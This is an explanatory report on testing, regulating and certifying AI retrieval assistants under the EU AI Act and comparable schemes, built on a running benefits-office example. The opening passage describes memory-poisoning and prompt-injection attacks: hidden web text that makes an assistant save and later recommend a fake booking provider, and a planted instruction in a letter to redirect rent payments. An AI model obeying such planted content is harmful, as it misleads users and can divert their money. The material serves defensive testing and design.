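EchoLeak worked only if Copilot retrieved the hostile email for the employee's question. An agent with saved memory can carry false content into later tasks even after the original page is gone. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example that Forcepoint published in August 2026. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, where hidden text names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider, and saves this as a fact. When the user's flight is canceled a month later, the assistant recommends the company.

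This example is hypothetical. TechRadar reports that researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on products including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. These demonstrations do not show whether criminals have used the method or how often it would work. The article cites laboratory success rates above 70% for one such attack, and a 2026 paper that calls the test conditions idealized.

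In this scenario, the assistant's saved memory changes but the model does not. A standard test before release would probably miss the problem, because testers often start each question with an empty memory so that earlier questions cannot affect the result. To catch it, they would have to let the assistant read the page in one session, delete the page, and ask about a canceled flight in another session.

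Forcepoint recommends saving each memory with its source and a risk score, and asking the user to confirm any that contradict an existing entry. If the benefits assistant had a memory, it could save an instruction from a landlord's letter to send all his tenants' rent to a new bank account. With Forcepoint's method, the software would give this memory a high risk score because it concerns payments, detect the conflict with the account already on file, and ask a caseworker before the assistant used the new one. If no earlier account were on file, there would be no conflict to detect, and the office would have to rely on the risk score or require confirmation of every new account.

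## What laws and standards require, and what a certificate can say

Few operators have to retest a released system, but the EU AI Act will require more of some of them. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider (the organization that develops it or sells it under its own name) must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The deployer (the organization that uses the system) has its own duties. In the running example, a software supplier is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. The Act would not normally cover a purely British office, so from here on the office in the example is in an EU country.

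### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, access to essential services is one of the areas in which the Act treats AI systems as high-risk under Annex III. The annex covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. An assistant that only explained published rules might fall outside it, but if the assistant tells claimants whether they qualify, the supplier would have trouble arguing that it is not high-risk.

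The provider first judges whether its system is high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that a provider may classify a system as not high-risk if the system only does preparatory work for a decision, and that the authorities can challenge this classification. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 covers only classification and leaves the obligations for later. Most chatbots that search a company's manuals are not high-risk, so the rules below do not apply to them, however often the manuals change.

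The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed these rules from their original date of August 2, 2026.

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New system in an Annex III area, such as essential services | From December 2, 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | From August 2, 2028 |
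| System released before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in its design |
| The same, if public authorities are meant to use it | By August 2, 2030, even without such a change |

If the benefits office starts using its assistant in early 2027 and doesn't change the design, it may therefore have until August 2030 to comply. Recital 177 of the Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", so whether a document update counts as one also matters for these older systems.

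Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a harmonized standard whose reference the EU has published, its system is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Without such a standard, the provider must work out for itself how accurate an assistant for claimants has to be.

### Accuracy, monitoring and paperwork

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle. The article sets no minimum score. The provider chooses the metrics and declares the results in the instructions for use.

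Article 13 adds that the instructions must state the tested accuracy, the accuracy users can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The benefits office's 94% figure from March 3 covers only tested accuracy. Expected accuracy concerns later use, with later documents, so the supplier also needs evidence of how accuracy changes when the rules database changes. At the least, the supplier should warn the office that an outdated page on the earnings limit will produce wrong replies.

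Providers must test before release, against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance (Article 9). Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still complies, but the Act does not set a schedule for tests after release. The technical documentation must include a monitoring plan. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance and a template for this plan, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

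Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. For a system with a document store, the most useful items are the dated and signed test reports, the main characteristics of the test data, and the detailed description of any changes the provider has determined in advance. Point 2(f) requires that description to explain how the system will continue to comply after those changes.

These provisions do not expressly require anyone to save a snapshot of the document store. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A claimant who complains in December about a reply from May could find that the office has already deleted the log. Article 12 requires a record of the reference database searched by a remote biometric identification system. A similar rule for document stores would make it much easier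 to trace a wrong reply.

The security rules in Article 15 also predate widespread concern about documents that carry instructions. The article mentions manipulation of training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but it does not name prompt injection. Its general wording still covers such attacks, because it requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and this includes a landlord who hides an instruction in a letter.

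### Is a document update a substantial modification?

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after its release that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes one becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The benefits office could therefore become legally responsible for the whole assistant if it added a document that changed the system in this way.

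The case against treating updates this way begins with Article 3(33), which defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, on the basis of which the system produces an output. A passage that the retriever finds and puts into the prompt fits this definition well. The Act has separate rules for input data, and Article 26 makes a deployer responsible for ensuring that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. On this reading, the office must keep its rules database current, but doing so changes only the system's input. The opposite reading could also have absurd results, because every letter that reached the inbox would count as a change to the system.

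One argument for treating updates as changes is that the Act regulates systems, and a model is only one part of a system. In an older benefits program, a programmer might have written the earnings limit into the code, and editing that code would clearly have changed the system. The same number is no less important to the result when it is stored in a searchable page. The rule on biometric logs also supports this reading, because it distinguishes the reference database from the input data checked against it. A rules database is more like that reference database than a claimant's question is. CERRE also lists the integration of additional data sources among system-level changes that may alter a system's risks.

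The second reading does not make every update substantial, because the change must still affect compliance or purpose. Accuracy should stay about the same if staff replace last year's limit with this year's, but it may fall below the level the supplier declared if they type £540 instead of £450. But a typing error needs quick correction, which the Act already provides for. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk as the Act defines it.

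Neither reading works well for every document. A court could reasonably treat routine letters as input and a new source as a change to the system. The table applies this approach to the benefits office.

| Change | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant sends a letter | Not a substantial modification | The letter is input to one case |
| Staff replace last year's payment rates | Not a substantial modification if the supplier planned for it | The purpose and the expected accuracy stay the same |
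| Staff give the assistant the investigators' manual | Possibly one | New material may change which harmful questions it answers |
| The office connects the assistant to the open web | Probably one | Strangers can now influence replies |
| Caseworkers start using it to select people for fraud checks | Very probably one | The intended purpose has changed |

The last row resembles an example in CERRE's paper. A retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then gives it performance reviews and attendance records so that it can also assess employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyzes video. CERRE says these changes together are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. In a variant, the retailer only retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and it is much less clear whether that is a substantial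 modification.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a useful comparison for the fourth row because its definition of substantial modification has the same structure. According to CERRE, the question under the Commission's draft guidance on that law is whether a software update introduces new threat vectors or enables new attack scenarios. Connecting an assistant to the web does both, even if nobody edits its code.

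Many small updates can also add up to a large change. CERRE suggests regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of minor changes has become substantial. For a document store, staff could do this by replaying questions against the original snapshot each time, not only the previous one. CERRE warns that such a check would add to the burden, and it favors leaving routine updates outside the rules. Its project received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. Companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, although CERRE states that the supporters bear no responsibility for the paper. In June 2026, CERRE still described the Commission's guidance on substantial modification as forthcoming.

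A change to another system can also affect the assistant. In another of CERRE's examples, a planned update to a hospital system that scores patients' risk before surgery changes what the scores mean. A second system uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The benefits office would face the same problem if its assistant retrieved case summaries written by another AI program, and the supplier changed how that program summarized cases.

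### Planning document changes in advance

A provider will want to avoid this uncertainty by planning for document updates before release. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to systems that "continue to learn" after release, and to their performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

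This allowance is a poor fit for an unchanged model with new documents. *Recital 128*, as published by the European Commission, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". When staff add a page to the rules database, the assistant searches and writes as it did before, but from different text. This is learning only in a loose sense, and the update is not automatic. The allowance fits better if an agent saves notes on past cases and uses them to handle new ones, because the system itself then changes how it works.

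A supplier that relies on the allowance should accept the duty that goes with it. Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. An assistant that retrieves its own old replies carries this risk whether or not it legally counts as a system that continues to learn.

The supplier may not need the allowance for learning systems in Article 43(4). Under Article 3(23), a change to any high-risk system is substantial only if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it. Article 43(4) probably explains how this general rule applies to systems whose changes are hard to describe individually. The existence of a separate rule could suggest that lawmakers meant to let only learning systems plan changes in advance, but Article 13 requires the instructions for any high-risk system to list any predetermined changes,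 and point 2(f) of Annex IV is not limited to learning systems either.

The plan still has to be specific. "The customer may change the documents" would cover anything from a corrected payment rate to a connection to the open web, and no test before release could show that the assistant would comply after both changes. A useful plan would name the sources, who may edit them, the kinds of edits, the tests that follow and the results that would stop a release. CERRE points out that a provider has a strategic choice between a broad initial assessment, which costs more at the start, and a narrow one, which leaves its customers with more reassessments later.

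### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with this approach. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each, as long as the manufacturer follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

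The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalized in December 2024, recommends that the manufacturer describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks, individually and together. The table gives an example of each of these three parts for a retrained model that reads scans, and applies the same structure to an invented device that advises doctors on doses from a library of guidelines.

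| Part of the plan | Retrained model | Library of reference documents |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining on new scans from the same type of scanner | Quarterly updates to guidelines from two named publishers |
| Modification protocol | Which scans to use, how to retrain, and what score the new model must reach | Who checks each new page, which questions staff replay, who updates the answer key, and what score is needed |
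| Impact assessment | The new model might be worse for some groups of patients | An old guideline might remain in the library, or a new one might displace another from the search results |

The protocol has to set the passing score before anyone sees a modification's test results. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. This prevents a manufacturer from lowering its standard after a disappointing test. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to list only changes that it knows how to test.

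Such a plan could plausibly cover a library of reference documents that the manufacturer supplies with the device, because the statute refers to changes to a device and does not limit plans to retrained models. However, the guidance was written mainly with changes to models in mind, and a library that the hospital maintains raises the same question as in Europe, whether the documents are part of the product or input to it. A plan would be hardest to justify for the open web, because the manufacturer has to test a modification before releasing it, and a website's owner can change a page without telling anyone.

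The two regulatory systems also differ in who reviews the plan. FDA staff examine it before the device reaches patients. For most Annex III systems, including one that assesses eligibility for benefits, the EU lets the provider do the conformity assessment itself, so the plan might not be read by anyone outside the provider unless an authority asks for it. The benefits office could partly make up for this by asking to see the plan before it signs the contract.

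### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Suppliers may also offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to develop or run AI responsibly. An auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organization assesses risks, monitors its systems, audits itself and corrects problems. Certificates usually run for three years, with shorter audits in between.

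The auditor does not measure how often an assistant is right. Two suppliers could hold the same certificate even if one's assistant answers 94% of claimants' questions correctly and the other's answers 70%. At the benefits office, an auditor could check that staff have a procedure for updating the rules database and that a second person approved the April edit. If both the editor and the approver overlooked the £540, the records would still show no problem.

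The certificate is still useful because it supports a claim about process, and a supplier with no procedure for updates is more likely to make mistakes and less likely to find them. The certificate may cover only one department or product, so buyers have reason to check its printed scope. It also does not establish compliance with the AI Act, because a general AI management system may not meet all the Act's requirements for a specific high-risk product, and only harmonized standards give the presumption of conformity.

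### Singapore's tests of working applications

A pilot in Singapore came closer to testing the assistant itself. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organizations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Several of the applications used retrieval, so the testers examined language models together with documents and other software, much as NIST does in its ARIA evaluations.

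Participants in the pilot found that ready-made test data seldom suited a particular application, and that deciding what to test took considerable work. The pilot's report advised testers to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output. For a retrieval system, this means checking which passages the retriever found before grading the reply. If the benefits assistant gives the wrong limit, a tester who has only the reply cannot tell whether the page was missing, out of date or misread, and the office would fix each fault differently.

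The report also advised caution in using AI models as judges, which fits the disagreements between automated safety graders in the refusal experiments. The pilot was meant to teach participants how to test and did not certify anyone. Still, it showed that outside firms can test the whole application, and examining intermediate steps, as the pilot did, would produce much of the evidence that a certificate needs.

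### A sample certificate for the benefits office

None of these schemes provides a certificate showing which statements about a retrieval system will remain true when its documents change. The benefits office and its supplier could write one to accompany the legal paperwork. The last column of the sample below classifies each line as a claim about the tested snapshot, later snapshots under stated conditions, any documents, or the office's process.

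| Line | What the certificate states | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, instructions, retriever settings and access rights on March 3 | Tested snapshot |
| Documents | Fingerprint of the rules database and its index on March 3, with an archived copy | Tested snapshot |
| Accuracy | 470 of 500 randomly chosen cases correct; 95% interval 91.5% to 96% | Tested snapshot |
| Serious errors | In 300 random cases, no qualifying claimant told that she does not qualify; true rate at most 1%, with 95% confidence | Tested snapshot |
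| Allowed sources | The rules database, which only named staff can edit, and the emails in each case; no web search | Later snapshots (condition) |
| Allowed changes | Staff may add, correct or delete pages on the benefits already covered, in up to three batches before next March | Later snapshots (condition) |
| Later accuracy | At least 90% after each batch, if the batch passes the check described below | Later snapshots |
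| Actions | No document can make the assistant send anything to an address other than the one in the case file | Any documents |
| Not covered | The accuracy of replies based on forged or mistaken documents | No claim |
| Monitoring | Caseworkers grade ten random replies every working day, and staff check the database on the day any new rule takes effect | Process |
| Records | The office keeps the document fingerprint, retrieved text and model version for each reply for two years, unless privacy rules require earlier deletion | Process |
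| Suspension | The office follows the list of events below | Process |
| Expiry | The certificate ends on March 2 of the following year | Process |

March's test is consistent with a failure rate of up to 8.5%, so a promise that the later rate will be at most 10% leaves 1.5 percentage points for changes in the documents. If the office relied on the carry-over bound alone, a batch of changes could affect no more than 1.5% of questions, and a change to a single popular leaflet might affect more than that. The office can allow more changes if caseworkers grade some of the affected questions.

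Before each batch goes live, staff therefore replay logged questions on a test copy and measure the share whose retrieved text or correct answer has changed since March 3. The batch passes if this share is no more than 4% and caseworkers find no more than 20 wrong replies in a random sample of 100 affected questions. With 20 wrong out of 100, the failure rate among affected questions is at most about 29%. These questions then add at most 4% × 29%, or about 1.2 points, to the overall rate, for a total of about 9.7%. That leaves a little room for sampling error in the share of affected questions. March's limit and the three later ones each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the office can be at least 90% confident that all four hold.

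This calculation treats a claimant's emails as part of her case, like her question, because they differ from one claimant to the next. It assumes that later cases resemble those in March. The daily grading is meant to catch changes in the mix of cases, as well as faults that the replays miss. The statement about serious errors does not extend to later snapshots. Even with no errors among 100 affected questions, the limit would rise above 1%, so the office would have to repeat the full 300-case test after each batch to keep making that statement.

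The line on actions stays true for documents added later only if the design works as the supplier says. An inspector would have to confirm that ordinary software outside the model checks every recipient, that no document can change the address in the case file, and that no other function can send text out. The supplier would naturally sign this line. The office should sign the lines on monitoring and records, since it does that work.

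Some events should suspend the whole certificate and others only part of it:

- If the assistant sends anything to a wrong address even once, the office stops it from sending mail and suspends every line about future behavior.
- If the supplier changes the model or its instructions, the lines on later accuracy and actions lapse until the supplier and the office have tested the new version.
- If a batch fails its check, or a new rule takes effect before the database includes it, the later-accuracy line lapses and caseworkers answer the affected questions.
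- If the daily grading raises an alarm, the later-accuracy line lapses until staff have found the cause.
- If the office connects a new source or gives more people permission to edit the database, the lines that depend on the allowed sources lapse until it has tested the new arrangement.
- If caseworkers stop grading replies for more than a week, the later-accuracy line lapses even though nobody has found an error.

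The results for March 3 stay on the certificate after any of these events, unless the office finds a fault in that test.

### Does this certify too little?

A claimant wants to know whether the reply she received is correct, but she can learn from the certificate only that at least 90% of replies should be. If the office sends 100 replies a day, up to ten could be wrong without breaching the certificate. Some of those errors may be trivial, but others could leave someone without money for rent. Serious errors therefore need to be reported separately, and the office may still want a caseworker to approve every reply that refuses support.

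A broader promise would need evidence that nobody has. The office can also use the sample certificate's exclusions to see where it needs other protections. For example, the certificate doesn't cover forged documents, so the office has to control who can edit the rules database.

A stronger criticism is that, under the AI Act, the supplier would normally assess the benefits assistant itself. The sample has the same weakness if only the supplier and the office sign it. Using outside assessors would not fully solve the problem. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, questions whether several of the Act's procedures suit AI systems. It argues that relying on procedures from other product laws leads to a classification that does not adequately consider risks specific to AI. Certificates from outside bodies can also last up to four years for Annex III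 systems, which is a long time for a document store that changes every week. An outside assessor would be most useful to the benefits office if it drew its own sample of cases, inspected the recipient check, and came back during the year to see whether the office was following the suspension rules.

### Does it cost small providers too much?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional compliance costs for certain high-risk systems and attributes it to the Commission. The estimate is secondhand, and actual costs will vary widely between systems.

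Even as a rough guide, this price shows why the legal status of a document update matters. If twelve monthly updates each required an assessment at that price, they would cost about €286,000 to €485,000 a year, more than most small suppliers could pay. Reassessment should actually cost much less. CERRE notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a provider need not repeat tests for aspects that a modification does not affect. For a document update, that would limit new testing mostly to the questions the update affects.

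The continuing work in the sample certificate is less demanding. If a caseworker needs five minutes to grade a reply, grading ten replies on each of 220 working days takes about 183 hours a year. Three checks of 100 affected questions add another 25 hours, bringing the total to roughly an eighth of one full-time job. The office would also have to pay for the tests in March, the archive and the inspection of the software.

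These costs are a greater burden for small organizations because sample size depends on the precision the office wants, and hardly at all on how many claimants it serves. An advice charity that sends ten replies a day would need the same 300 clean tests as a national agency to support a 1% limit. But if the charity followed the monitoring line in the sample certificate, its staff would already be grading every reply. They could instead read each reply before sending it, which would protect clients better and make most of the certificate unnecessary.

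The Omnibus reduces the paperwork for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may give the technical documentation in a simplified form that the Commission is to provide. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may also simplify parts of their quality management. A small supplier still has to show that its system is accurate and secure.

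Sharing the work would probably save more. The recipient check is the same software for every customer, so a supplier can pay for one inspection and give all of them the results. If twenty local offices apply the same national rules, they can maintain one rules database, test each batch once and divide the cost. Each office would still have to test its own inbox, access rights and any local guidance it adds.
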